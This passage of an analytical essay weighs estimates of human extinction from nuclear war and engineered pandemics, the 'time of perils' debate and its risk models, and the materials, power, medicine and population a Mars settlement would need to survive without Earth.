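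The atmospheric scientist Brian Toon, one of Xia's co-authors, is more pessimistic. In the abstract for a Stanford lecture in October 2026, CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), he wrote that estimates of deaths "range from none to Earth's population". He thinks that environmental changes and the breakdown of society could kill about ten times as many people as the explosions, a number approaching everyone alive. He compares the mechanism with the asteroid impact of 66 million years ago, which he calls physically similar but more extreme. About 75% of known species died out after the impact. This shows that a darkened sky can drive species to extinction, but humans, unlike dinosaurs, can store grain, burn fuel for heat and sail to warmer coasts.

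These judgements all concern today's arsenals. The number of warheads in the world peaked at more than 70,000 in the 1980s and had fallen to about 12,500 by 2023, the great majority of them American or Russian. New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals, could not be extended beyond February 2026, and Ord expected stockpiles to grow. If they grew several times over, that would weaken his main reason for thinking that nuclear war would leave survivors.

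### What engineering could change about a disease

ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could kill everyone by itself. The disease would have to reach almost every person on Earth and kill, or make infertile, almost everyone it reached. Evolution doesn't favour that combination, because a germ that quickly kills its victims often loses the chance to infect others. Natural diseases also usually arise in one place, so people elsewhere have some warning.

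People who alter pathogens are free of some of these limits. A weapon-maker need not care whether the germ survives in the long run, and could seek out properties that rarely occur together in nature. Some scientists also make pathogens more dangerous to study them, and Ord has argued that such germs escape from laboratories by accident more often than people realise. A disease could also attack crops and cause a famine. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites work by Anjali Gopal and colleagues on two ways engineered disease might bring down civilization. A fast outbreak could leave too few people to run food, water and power supplies, or an infection with a long delay before symptoms could reach most of humanity unnoticed. Some people could survive either collapse.

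A pathogen that needs people to spread becomes less likely to reach the last survivors, because each death removes a potential carrier and the survivors meet less often as their numbers fall. People also vary genetically, so a few may resist a disease that kills nearly everyone else. Isolation can protect others. During the 1918 pandemic, American Samoa kept ships away and had no influenza deaths, while nearby Western Samoa let an infected ship land and lost about a fifth of its people. Remote islands, polar research stations and submarines at sea would offer similar protection today if their occupants heard about the outbreak in time and could stay apart until it ended. A disease with a long incubation period could reach these refuges before anyone noticed the outbreak, and one that persisted in animals or soil could infect people when they came out.

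Researchers draw very different conclusions from these facts. In 2017 Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie judged the chance that a biological weapon would be the main cause of human extinction to be extremely low, without ruling it out. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 over a century. David Thorstad, in *Exaggerating the risks*, argues that Ord does not justify a figure that high. He notes that many of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's numbers are orders of magnitude lower, and he thinks that even those rest on little credible evidence. Thorstad's complaint has force, because the fact that biotechnology is becoming cheaper and easier to use makes a deadly pandemic more likely but is much weaker evidence that a pandemic could reach everybody.

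### Mirror bacteria

A proposed organism called a mirror bacterium might reach people who had isolated themselves. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. Every known organism builds its proteins and DNA from the same form of each molecule. In principle, scientists could build a bacterium entirely from the opposite forms.

In December 2024, 38 scientists called for a halt to work towards mirror bacteria. One of them, the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, had been doing such work herself. The group argued that mirror bacteria would probably get past the defences of people, animals and plants, because immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shapes of their molecules. The microbes and viruses that prey on ordinary bacteria would probably not attack them either. ÓhÉigeartaigh recounts that the scientists warned of lethal infections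 on an unprecedented scale.

Unlike a pandemic virus, a bacterium living in soil and water would not need contact between people to spread, so it could keep spreading after most people had died. It could also destroy crops and wild plants. Closing an island's harbour might only delay its arrival. If the scientists are right about how such an organism would behave, the argument that scattered groups would survive is much weaker than it is for an ordinary virus.

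Nobody has built a mirror bacterium, however, and the group thought that doing so was at least a decade away. How well one would feed and grow outside a laboratory is also uncertain. The scientists who might have made one raised the alarm themselves, so people still have time to prevent the danger by agreeing not to create it. The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health, a panel convened by the medical journal, left mirror life out of its 2026 ranking of dangers to health because its members thought it too early to quantify the risk, according to *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026).

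### How artificial intelligence changes the biological risk

The Lancet Commission rated nuclear war followed by famine and malicious uses of AI, including the creation of new biological weapons, as the two threats with "extinction potential" before 2100. It considered both improbable. It left out asteroids and supervolcanoes because it thought each was very unlikely this century.

In 2024 Ord extended Hawking's worry about small laboratories. Hardly anyone wants to start a catastrophic pandemic, but as techniques spread and more people become able to start one, the chance grows that one of them will want to. Language models such as ChatGPT could speed this up by teaching people what would otherwise take years of training to learn. Ord concluded that these models will increase the risk of bioterrorism unless developers remove such abilities. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI both released models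 with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon.

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American organisation that studies prediction, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity how likely it was, each year, that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000. The median answer was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% when the experts assumed that AI could match a team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most of them expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but tests suggested that a model had already done so. Assuming stronger safeguards as well, including checks on orders for synthetic DNA, the experts lowered their estimate to 0.4%.

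The fivefold rise applies to epidemics that kill at least 100,000 people, and Covid killed far more than that without threatening the species. AI may well increase the number of attempts without making the worst of them more deadly. It would raise the risk of extinction more directly if it also helped people design diseases worse than any natural outbreak could be, but the survey did not ask about that. Defences have also improved. Ord noted that scientists produced several Covid vaccines within a year, when most experts had expected to wait at least two. He was also hopeful about filtering the air in shared buildings and using genetic sequencing to detect an unknown germ before doctors noticed patients.

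### Putting the estimates side by side

No one can calculate p, the chance that nuclear war or engineered disease ends humanity, from past cases, because there are none. The published figures are judgements, and people reached them in quite different ways.

In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 6, a figure he discussed in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). AI accounts for most of it, at 1 in 10. He gave engineered pandemics 1 in 30, nuclear war 1 in 1,000 and natural pandemics 1 in 10,000. These estimates are his own judgment after surveying the research, and according to *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, he warned readers that he meant them only to show the right order of magnitude. In his 2024 revision he said that nuclear risk had gone up,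 but he gave no new figure for nuclear war or for pandemics.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, brought together 80 experts on particular dangers and 89 "superforecasters", people who had done unusually well at predicting events over short periods. They made their own forecasts, joined teams and tried to persuade one another, with prizes for accuracy. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, the two groups did not reach the agreement the organisers had hoped for. The institute's summary, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, puts the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters.

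For the argument about Mars, the figures for separate causes matter more than the totals.

| Who estimated | Event and period | Nuclear war | Engineered disease | All causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | 0.1% | 3.3% | 17% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left by 2100 | 0.55% | 1% | 6% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left by 2100 | 0.074% | 0.01% | 1% |

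AI accounts for much of each total, so an advocate who quotes 1 in 6 or 6% to support a refuge from nuclear war and engineered disease overstates the danger from those two causes.

The estimates for engineered disease are the least reliable. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* reports that the tournament's funders worried about spreading dangerous information, so the organisers kept questions about extinction by pathogens out of the main event. Participants answered them in separate surveys before and after it, and only seven biological-risk experts completed the second.

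The Lancet Commission's report of October 2026 gives the chance of extinction by AI as 3% according to specialists and 0.4% according to superforecasters. Anderson (2026) points out in *Is The World Ending?* that these figures come from the same 2022 tournament as the earlier estimates. They are therefore not independent confirmation, and the table does not list them as a fourth row.

Some of the gaps between the rows come from differing definitions. Ord counted any permanent loss of humanity's prospects, including a collapse from which people never recover, while the tournament forecasters estimated the chance that fewer than 5,000 people would remain. Both definitions include outcomes in which some people survive. Ord's estimates also cover a period about 20 years longer. These differences can't explain the hundredfold gap between the two tournament groups on engineered disease, because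 both groups answered identical questions.

The two groups disagreed less about the chance of a smaller catastrophe from engineered disease than about the chance of extinction. The tournament also asked about disasters that kill more than 10% of humanity within five years. For engineered disease, the median expert gave 3% and the median superforecaster 0.8%, less than a fourfold difference. Dividing each group's figure for extinction by its figure for catastrophe gives a rough estimate of how likely its members thought a catastrophe was to kill everyone, about one in three for the experts and one in eighty for the superforecasters. This method is crude, since the median forecaster on one question may not be the median on the other. Most of the dispute is therefore about *The Economist*'s objection, whether a plague that kills hundreds of millions would go on to kill nearly everybody.

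For nuclear war, the same calculation puts the chance that a catastrophe would end humanity at about 1 in 15 for the experts, who gave catastrophe an 8% chance, and 1 in 54 for the superforecasters, who gave it 4%. The two groups are closer here, probably because the worst case is easier to picture and both can draw on climate models.

Different habits of thought probably explain much of the remaining disagreement between forecasters and specialists. Good forecasters usually start from how often something has happened before and want strong reasons to depart from that rate, and humanity has never wiped itself out. Specialists in dangerous pathogens spend years studying how things could go wrong, and people who were already worried are more likely to enter the field. Forecasters can be misled because past rates are a poor guide to new technology, while specialists can be misled because a vivid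 scenario seems likelier than it is when people forget that every step in it has to happen.

Forecasters' track records cannot settle how likely extinction is. Forecasts about the next few years can be checked, but accuracy on those does not prove accuracy about 2100, and no one would survive to confirm a correct prediction of extinction.

### Three values for p

When the tournament's figures are extended to a full century, the combined risk from nuclear war and engineered disease is about 0.1% according to the superforecasters and about 2% according to the experts. Ord's figures add up to about 3.4%. Rounded values of 0.1%, 1% and 3% over 100 years cover most of this range.

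| Value of p | Who would hold it |
|---|---|
| Low: 0.1% | Someone who agrees with the superforecasters that nearly every catastrophe leaves survivors |
| Middle: 1% | Someone between the two tournament groups |
| High: 3% | Someone who accepts Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics |

Turyshev also uses 1%, but only as an example, so the match doesn't support the middle value. Thorstad's doubts could justify a figure well below the low value. The high value probably overstates the chance that everyone dies, because Ord's definition also includes collapse without recovery. Someone who thinks that mirror bacteria can be built and are likely to escape might still choose a higher value.

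Even the low value supports the claim that human weapons are more dangerous to the species than natural hazards. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculated in 2019, from the survival of the genus *Homo*, that natural causes carry less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of extinction a year, or about 0.01% a century. The low value is roughly nine times that upper limit. But ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a warning from the risk researcher Seth Baum that modern civilization may be fragile in ways that early humans were not, so their survival record may understate the natural risk we face.

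In the example, the chance that a settlement saves the species is proportional to p. With Turyshev's other illustrative values (readiness after 30 years, a q of 0.9 and danger spread evenly over time), that chance would be about 0.06% for the low value of p, 0.6% for the middle one and 1.9% for the high one. An uneven spread would change all three results, and the evidence from the nuclear age so far is mixed on whether the danger will fall.

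## Checking whether the danger is temporary

The estimates of p cover one century, but the case for Mars also depends on how dangerous later centuries are. A danger that never ended would probably reach the settlers too, and one that ended soon might be over before the settlement was self-sufficient. The advocates' case is strongest if the danger lasts beyond that point and then ends.

The time of perils hypothesis, which philosophers named after Sagan's phrase, is the claim that risk is high now but will later fall permanently. Thorstad (2022) examined it in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, using Ord and Thomas Adamczewski's model. He refined the argument in *High risk, low reward*, an article in *Philosophy and Public Affairs*.

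### A risk that never changes

The model starts from two assumptions. Every century of human life has the same value, v, and in every century there is the same chance, r, that humanity dies out. A century counts only if people survive it. The chance of surviving the next century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving the next two is (1 − r)², and so on. Adding up all the centuries, each weighted by the chance that people live through it, gives the expected value of the future:

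v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

Thorstad uses a risk of 20% per century to represent a pessimist's view. At that level, the whole future is worth only four centuries like this one, compared with 999 at a risk of 0.1%.

Suppose people halve this century's risk and leave later centuries as dangerous as before. If the risk was 20%, humanity's chance of getting through the century rises by ten percentage points, and if it was 2%, by one. Getting through this century is worth v/r, counting the century itself, where v is the value of a century and r is the risk per century. That comes to 5 centuries at a 20% risk and 50 at 2%. The ten-point gain is ten times larger but protects a future one tenth as long, so both gains are worth half a century.

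The level of risk cancels out in the same way for a cut of any proportion. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by f × r, and survival is worth v/r, so the gain is always f × v, which can't exceed v, the value of one century. If the cut is instead a fixed number of percentage points, the gain is smaller when the risk is higher. Lowering the risk by one percentage point is worth a twentieth of a century's value if the risk is 20% per century, and half a century's value if it is 2%.

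Later centuries could be better than this one, with more people living longer lives. Thorstad allowed for this by letting value grow from one century to the next. If it grows with the square of the number of centuries elapsed, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 4.5 centuries like this one at a 20% risk per century, and almost 50,000 at 0.2%. Growth adds much more when the risk is low because humanity is more likely to survive to the best centuries.

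He was arguing against philosophers who think that reducing the risk of extinction has astronomical value, far beyond that of fighting poverty or disease. A Mars settlement could be worth its cost without being that valuable. But advocates who appeal to Parfit's point about the loss of all later generations assume there will be a great many of them, which is unlikely if the risk stays high permanently.

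### A dangerous period that ends

Thorstad thinks the pessimist's best option is to suppose that the risk stays at r for N centuries and then drops to a much lower level for good. Almost all the benefit of acting now then comes from the safe period. This part of the benefit is the product of the cut in this century's risk, the chance of surviving the rest of the dangerous period, and the value of the safe future.

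If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and then falls to 0.01%, removing a tenth of this century's risk raises the chance of surviving it by 2 percentage points. Humanity then has an 80% chance of surviving the second century, and the safe period after that has an expected length of 9,999 centuries. Multiplying these three numbers gives an expected gain of about 160 centuries. The table shows the gain, in centuries of human life, for other durations and levels of later risk.

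| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

(The text of both papers gives 160 for a later risk of 0.1%, but Thorstad's formula and his own table give 16.)

*High risk, low reward* explains the pattern with an example. Someone who faces a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend, with a long and happy life afterwards, should spend heavily on surviving the weekend. If the same daily risk lasted a year, they would almost certainly die whatever they did, and would do better to enjoy the time they had.

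The steep fall from left to right comes from the 20% risk, though. With a risk of 1% a century that later drops to 0.01%, the same one-tenth cut is worth about 10 centuries if the danger lasts for two centuries and still about 6 if it lasts for fifty. So people who think the danger is modest don't need to assume it will be short. But the 1% has to cover every cause, and the middle value of p covers only nuclear war and engineered disease. A reader who also accepts Ord's 1 in 10 for AI has a total well above 1%, and does need the danger to be short.

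### Why the risk might fall

Pessimists usually think the risk is high because people have invented powerful new technologies. Thorstad points out that people will keep inventing them, so the same reasoning suggests the risk will rise. Anyone who expects the risk to fall has to explain what will change.

**Better institutions.** Sagan thought humanity had gained power without gaining the wisdom to match. Ord hopes it will mature, much as a person does, by acquiring virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad objects that neither explains why this should happen soon or how much it would lower the risk. He argues that if a country with 5% of the world's people began to care equally about everyone, it would have twenty times as many people to protect, and so at most twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction. But a pessimist who puts the risk at 20% and needs it to reach 0.01% needs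 a two-thousandfold fall. Governments can try to become more patient by appointing commissioners or citizens' assemblies to speak for future generations, but voters may reject a government much more patient than they are.

The twentyfold limit is less decisive than it looks, because it applies to how much governments care and not to what they achieve. A ban that everyone obeys could remove a danger almost completely. Making that reduction last is harder. Governments have cut their nuclear arsenals steeply since the 1980s, but with New START gone, no treaty stops the United States or Russia from building more. The risk would fall for good only if every later government kept to the agreements, or if something made breaking them very difficult.

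In 2020, Leopold Aschenbrenner gave an economic reason to think the danger is temporary. Some economists think pollution follows an "environmental Kuznets curve", rising as a country gets richer and then falling, because people who already have plenty gain little from buying more and care more about clean air. Aschenbrenner argued that the risk of extinction could follow the same curve. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the time of perils, but he has several doubts. In Aschenbrenner's model, consumption creates the danger, whereas bioterrorism grows out of advances in technology. Safety research can also be dangerous, since a country able to push asteroids away from Earth could push one towards it. And the model assumes that society spends the ideal amount on safety, but each country would prefer that others pay.

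Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, answered the first doubt by treating technology as the source of danger. In their model, a planner decides how much of the consumption that technology makes possible to give up for safety. In a poor society, the sacrifice hurts more and the future looks less valuable, so the planner accepts the danger. As the society gets richer, the sacrifice hurts less and there is more to lose, so the planner gives up more, which is why they write that "Safety is a luxury". If the benefit of extra consumption shrinks fast enough as people get richer, the risk rises, peaks and then falls quickly enough for humanity to have a real chance of long-term survival.

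That last condition is strict, since it requires the risks of all future periods to add up to a finite total. A risk that started at 20% per century and halved every century would satisfy it, leaving about a 65% chance that humanity never dies out from these causes. If the risk instead fell to 0.01% per century and stayed there, the total would grow without limit, even though humanity would last a million years on average.

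The newer model still includes a planner who carries out the best policy, which the real world lacks. Thorstad's worry about countries leaving the expense to each other therefore still applies, most of all to engineered disease, where the least careful laboratory could cause the disaster. The model gives good reason to expect richer societies to want more safety, but less reason to expect that they will all get it.

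This also matters for Musk's fear that technology will decline. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. People would be safer for a while, but they would have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs and biological hazards again, and if such shocks happened often enough, a catastrophe would be almost certain. In the latest version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) find that once any risky technology exists, the growth rate that minimises total risk is usually above zero. By this reasoning, a collapse of technology could both end the opportunity to settle Mars and prolong the danger.

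Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, describes in an online comment what safer technology might look like. Cheap detectors, barriers and sterilisation could protect people against any germ. Advanced technology could let countries outside a nuclear war survive the nuclear winter, and local manufacturing would help them recover from disrupted trade. He thinks humanity has a better than even chance of reaching a stable state like this. These inventions are all plausible, and some are close to existing tools, but Shulman only lists them and does not argue that defence will stay ahead of attack.

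Advocates of settlement argue that the danger will end when people live on many planets. Thorstad agrees that this would protect against natural hazards, but those make up only a tiny part of the risk. Settlements around distant stars might have years of warning of a disaster elsewhere, but he doesn't expect any to exist for many millennia. He doubts that settlements within the solar system would do much against engineered disease or hostile AI, which might reach them too. Matthew Rendall disputes this in *Space settlement and the time of perils* because he expects some settlements to cut themselves off deliberately.

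However, if a Mars settlement is supposed to end the danger, advocates can't also treat the danger being temporary as a separate reason to build it. To establish that the settlement would end the danger, they would have to show that it would survive most of the catastrophes that kill everyone on Earth, which is already the argument's third premise.

### How strong the assumption of constant risk is

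Nobody in this dispute thinks the risk has always been high, because humanity would then almost certainly have died out long ago. If the risk is high today, it must have risen recently, and the question is whether it will stay high or fall again. Humanity has lived with a very low risk for nearly all of its history, so a return to that level is plausible, and there is no more reason to assume by default that the risk will stay high than that it will fall.

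This reply shows that we shouldn't presume the risk will stay high, but it gives no positive reason to expect a fall. The risk was low in the past, when the world had no nuclear weapons or genetic engineering, and people aren't likely to forget either technology.

A better reply starts from uncertainty about the yearly risk of extinction. Economists often assume a fixed risk each year, and the *Stern Review*, the British government's 2006 study of climate change, used 0.1%. In *Extinction risk and longtermism*, Rendall calculates that this rate would give humanity about a 90% chance of surviving a century and less than 1 chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought Stern's figure at least ten times too high. At 0.01% a year, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 37%. Someone who finds the two rates equally believable should average the chances of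 survival, which gives about 18%, rather than the yearly rates, which would give 0.4%. Over long periods, the average depends almost entirely on the lower rate, because humanity would be very unlikely to survive at the higher one. Shulman makes the same point, drawing on the economist Martin Weitzman.

The same reasoning applies to the time of perils. Rendall would give a 5% or 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the danger lasts two centuries and then falls to 0.01% per century, and a 90% chance that it stays at 20% per century for ever. In Thorstad's model, removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth about 16 centuries, compared with a tenth of a century if the risk were certain to stay high. Even if Thorstad is probably right, most of the value comes from the chance that he is wrong. Rendall admits that his percentages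 are only a personal judgement, and lower ones would reduce the result. It would also be smaller if the risk fell for a while and then rose again.

Nuclear arsenals are dangerous for as long as they exist, so the chance of a disaster adds up over time. Other dangers come from a transition, such as the first development of a superhuman AI, and people who get through it may not face the same danger again. Rendall thinks that treating both kinds alike exaggerates the long-run risk. This matters less for the Mars argument than for the wider debate, because the nuclear and biological dangers that the settlement is meant to insure against are mainly lasting ones. Cheap genetic engineering, for example, would still be available after the world had survived a decade of it.

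Both of Thorstad's papers leave out one possible reason for the risk to fall. A very capable AI with good aims might hold the other dangers down for as long as civilisation lasts, perhaps by enforcing treaties against weapons of mass destruction, as Shulman suggests. Thorstad sets this aside because it depends on questions about AI that he could not settle in one paper. That is reasonable in an article, but it means he has cast doubt on several of the other arguments for the time of perils hypothesis without showing that the hypothesis is false.

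### Three futures for Mars

To illustrate the consequences for a settlement, Turyshev assumes that p is 1% a century, the settlement is ready after 30 years, and q is 0.9. These values are not estimates.

If all the danger lies in the next 30 years, the settlement saves nobody, because it becomes self-sufficient just as the danger ends. People who expect AI to bring lasting safety within a few decades should also expect the danger from nuclear war and engineered disease to end before a city on Mars could survive without Earth. That would remove most of the reason to build the settlement as insurance.

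**The risk falls late.** Suppose the danger continues at 1% a century for three centuries and then drops to almost nothing. The settlement is ready for 270 of those 300 years and has about a 2.4% chance, or 1 in 40, of saving the species. The argument for Mars is strongest in this case, because the settlers would also inherit most of a long and safe future. But whatever ends the danger has to work on Mars as well. If that is a set of institutions that grew up on Earth over several centuries, the survivors would have to build their own.

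If the risk never falls from 1% a century, humanity on Earth alone would last 100 centuries on average. One settlement would add about 90 centuries if the settlers then faced the same risk alone. At a constant 20%, humanity on Earth would last about 5 centuries and the settlement would add 4.5. Survivors could do much better if they always founded another self-sufficient world before the next disaster. Only one catastrophe in ten would then be fatal, and humanity would last about 1,000 centuries at a 1% risk and 50 at 20%. A single settlement would therefore delay extinction, but lasting protection would require survivors to keep founding new ones.

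These figures are in centuries and don't account for how many people live in each one. If a settlement of a million people lasted 90 centuries, its people would live about as many years in total as everyone on Earth lives in thirteen months. If its population grew by 1% a year and had enough room, it would reach eight billion in about 900 years. The settlement would have a 91% chance of lasting that long if its risk of dying out were 1% a century, and a 13% chance if the risk were 20%.

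## Deciding what a settlement must do to survive without Earth

The calculations so far assume a settlement that can live without Earth. Musk proposed a test for that in October 2020, when Robert Zubrin, the founder of the Mars Society, interviewed him at the society's annual conference. Inverse's *SpaceX Mars city* reports that his "acid test" was whether Mars would die out if the ships from Earth stopped coming for any reason, from something banal to nuclear armageddon. SpaceX was aiming for a city by 2050, but Musk thought it would probably not become self-sustaining in his lifetime.

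The test is a good one, but it doesn't specify how long the ships stay away or whether anyone on Earth is still alive. An outpost with full warehouses would pass it for a year or two. If a bankrupt company or a hostile government grounded the ships, engineers on Earth could still answer the settlers' questions and send them software, and flights might resume ten years later. After an extinction, the settlers would get no help from Earth and no ship would ever come. Premise 3, that a settlement would survive some of the catastrophes that kill everyone on Earth, depends on the settlement passing the test under these harder conditions.

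### Stocks, losses and machines

Turyshev turns the test into bookkeeping. For each material that settlers can't live without, he tracks how the stock changes:

change in stock = local production + imports − losses − material that growth takes up

Once ships stop arriving, every essential stock has to stay above a safe minimum without imports. If local production can't cover losses and growth, the time left is the usable stock divided by the yearly shortfall. Recycling doesn't count as production here because it only reduces losses.

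A town of 1,000 people who each use 4 kilograms of water a day would use 1,460 tonnes a year. The International Space Station recovers about 98% of the water it collects. At that rate the town would lose 29.2 tonnes a year, and a reserve of 200 tonnes would last just under seven years. Even with 99.9% recovery, the reserve would run out after 137 years. If the settlers also extracted 20 tonnes of water a year from Martian ice, the shortfall at 98% recovery would drop to 9.2 tonnes and the reserve would last almost 22 years. With recovery above about 98.6%, there would be no shortfall. A settlement can therefore manage with imperfect recycling as long as it produces enough to replace what it loses.

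The settlement fails when any one essential supply runs out, and some run out much faster than others. If the machines that clean the air stopped in a sealed town of 100,000 cubic metres, 1,000 people would breathe out enough carbon dioxide to reach the top of Turyshev's control range in about 16 hours. Oxygen would become a problem after days, and food after months.

When a plant breaks down, crews have to repair it before the stock of whatever it supplies runs out, and the plant then needs spare capacity to catch up. If a waste-water plant is down for ten days in every 35, it must do 35 days' work in the other 25, so it needs 1.4 times the capacity it would need if it never broke down. With any less, the backlog grows with each breakdown, and even a bigger tank eventually overflows.

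Machines follow a similar balance:

change in working equipment = newly installed equipment − the share that wears out × existing equipment

The more equipment a town has, the more of it wears out each year. If factories and shipments supply a fixed tonnage a year, the town's equipment can grow only until all of that supply goes to replacing what wears out.

### A town of a thousand

Turyshev applies the equipment balance to a town of 1,000 residents with 30 tonnes of equipment each. Half is industrial machinery, vehicles and tools, and the rest is pressurized buildings, farm equipment, power, cooling, life support and medical equipment. He assigns each class a working life, from 10 years for life support to 50 years for pressurized buildings. These are design assumptions, since nobody has run such equipment on Mars.

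With those lifetimes, about 5% of the equipment wears out each year, or 1.5 tonnes per resident. If the population also grows by 1% a year, equipping the newcomers adds 0.3 tonnes per existing resident, for a total of about 1.8 tonnes per resident each year. The whole town would need 1,810 tonnes a year, eight times the weight of the dry food its people would eat. With shorter or longer equipment lifetimes, the total ranges from 1.2 to 3.3 tonnes per resident.

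Wear also limits how large the town can become. A town that started with 3,000 tonnes of equipment and added 1,000 tonnes a year would never reach its target of 30,000 tonnes. It would level off just below 20,000 tonnes, where equipment would wear out as fast as the town added it. If it added 3,000 tonnes a year, it would reach the target in about 13 years.

Importing all the replacement equipment from Earth would take about 39 shiploads of 100 tonnes at every launch window. Making it on Mars would avoid those deliveries but add 7.75 megawatts to the town's electricity use. The town uses 11.8 megawatts on average before it manufactures anything, more than half of it for crop lamps, so the total would be 19.5 megawatts. Turyshev's range is 17 to 26 megawatts, depending on how long the equipment lasts. NASA has asked industry for a lunar reactor of at least 100 kilowatts, and the town would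 need about 195 reactors of that minimum size, plus spares for breakdowns.

An independent settlement is heavier and needs more power than one that relies on Earth, and its factories and generators also wear out. Cheap rockets weaken the incentive to invest in independence, because the cheaper it is to ship a pump to Mars, the less a company gains by making one there. Turyshev points out that local repair can still be worth having for safety when imports cost less, but somebody has to be willing to pay for that safety.

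### The last one per cent

Settlers would probably find the heaviest things easiest to supply for themselves. They can use diggers to pile up soil as shielding, and Mars has iron ore, silicates for glass, and ice. But Turyshev warns that a factory making 99% of its products by weight could depend completely on Earth for the last 1%. Extra steel can't replace a missing sensor, seal or catalyst. A settlement that measured its progress in tonnes might therefore look almost independent while still needing small shipments from Earth to survive.

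He gives the example of a plant that makes 100 tonnes a year of one type of product, enough to meet the town's entire demand for it, but would still need 16 tonnes a year of materials and support from Earth. To be independent, a settlement has to supply the whole network, including what the factories themselves use up. If making bearings takes steel, making steel takes furnaces and building furnaces takes bearings, each factory has to produce more than the others consume.

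Medicines show how quickly the last 1% can run out. In 2023 the space station carried 106 medicines, and 91 had shelf-life records. For 54 of those, the longest shelf life on any label was three years or less. Launch windows are 26 months apart, so missing one would leave 52 months between deliveries, long enough for more than half of the medicines with records to expire. An expired drug doesn't stop working at once, and when researchers exposed four kinds of tablet to simulated space radiation, the tablets broke down no faster than normal over periods of up to 34 months. But nobody has tested the full set of medicines, and a settlement without Earth would need new drugs indefinitely.

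Diagnosis has the same weakness. The station's portable blood analyser needs an access code, regular software updates and refrigerated cartridges that last six months. Without these, a doctor on Mars could have a working analyser but no valid way to use it.

Chips are harder to judge because they weigh little and settlers could store them. Turyshev calculates how many spares a town would need for 20 identical units that each last 30 years on average. Eight spares would give a better than 99% chance of lasting five years without supplies. The same formula gives nearly fifty spares for fifty years, which would fit in a cupboard. Relying on such a stockpile means assuming that stored parts don't age, that no design fault affects them all, and that they still work with whatever the settlers have changed. Radiation can also damage electronics suddenly as well as gradually. If the settlers could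 repair a failed unit in about five weeks, they would need only one spare.

Stockpiles could give a settlement decades to learn to make simpler controllers, which may be the most realistic route to independence. An imported reactor core could also last for decades, but not indefinitely. Turyshev would describe such a settlement by how long it can last, and would call it "self-sustaining" only if it could renew everything essential.

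### How many people

Published estimates of the minimum population range from 22 to a million because researchers were asking different questions. *Challenges for the human immune system after leaving Earth* reports the figure of 22, which comes from a computer simulation described in *An Exploration of Mars Colonization with Agent-Based Modeling* (2023). In the simulation, settlers with four personality types live through 28 years of work and accidents. They have plenty of resources because the study focuses on how they get along, and a colony counts as stable if at least ten people remain. The result helps estimate the smallest crew for a supplied station, but not the population a settlement would need to survive without Earth.

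Salotti (2020), in *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet*, estimates that a settlement needs at least 110 people to do all the work necessary for survival. He compares the hours people have for work with the hours survival requires. He estimates that about 31% of people's time is left for work after subtracting sleep, meals, washing, childhood and old age. He counts raising children, cooking and social life as work. He then lists the jobs, from farming to making solar cells, and estimates how long each would take a person living alone.

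The larger a settlement is, the fewer hours each person must work, because settlers can share. One oxygen plant can serve everybody, so Salotti assumes that with 100 people, the hours each spends on oxygen fall to one twenty-fifth of what a lone settler would need. He assumes that farming hours fall only to a quarter, because every extra person needs extra food. At 110 people, the total hours each person must work drop below the hours available.

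He assumes that the settlers arrive at a finished base and live under one dome, breathing air that is 80% oxygen at about a third of Earth's pressure. They grow their crops in sunlight, filter water through natural materials and do without computers or robots, yet make their own solar cells and spacesuits, which he admits would be difficult. They might accept less radiation shielding in order to have windows, which would shorten their lives by three to five years. Developing a modern society would take centuries.

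The arithmetic is also imprecise. Salotti estimates that a lone settler would spend 5,640 hours per Martian year making metal, give or take 3,800. With the hours and sharing factors in his tables, his formula gives about 250 people, not 110. He calls the result a rough estimate and leaves assessing the chance of success to later studies. He also recommends large reserves, because one accident could cripple such a small workforce.

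A settlement cut off from Earth would need enough people to avoid dangerous inbreeding. Salotti cites simulations by Marin and Beluffi in which a group on a voyage lasting many generations could reasonably survive if it started with more than 98 people. Turyshev calculates that about 390 people could keep inbreeding to 5% over 40 generations, or roughly a thousand years, and about 2,000 could keep it to 1%. The 5% level is slightly below that in children of first cousins. Both figures count only people who contribute equally to the next generation, so the whole population would have to be larger. *Mars Colonization* cites an estimate by Impey that long-term survival needs at least 5,000 people. Frozen sperm and embryos from donors on Earth could reduce these numbers if the settlers could keep the freezers running and have healthy pregnancies.

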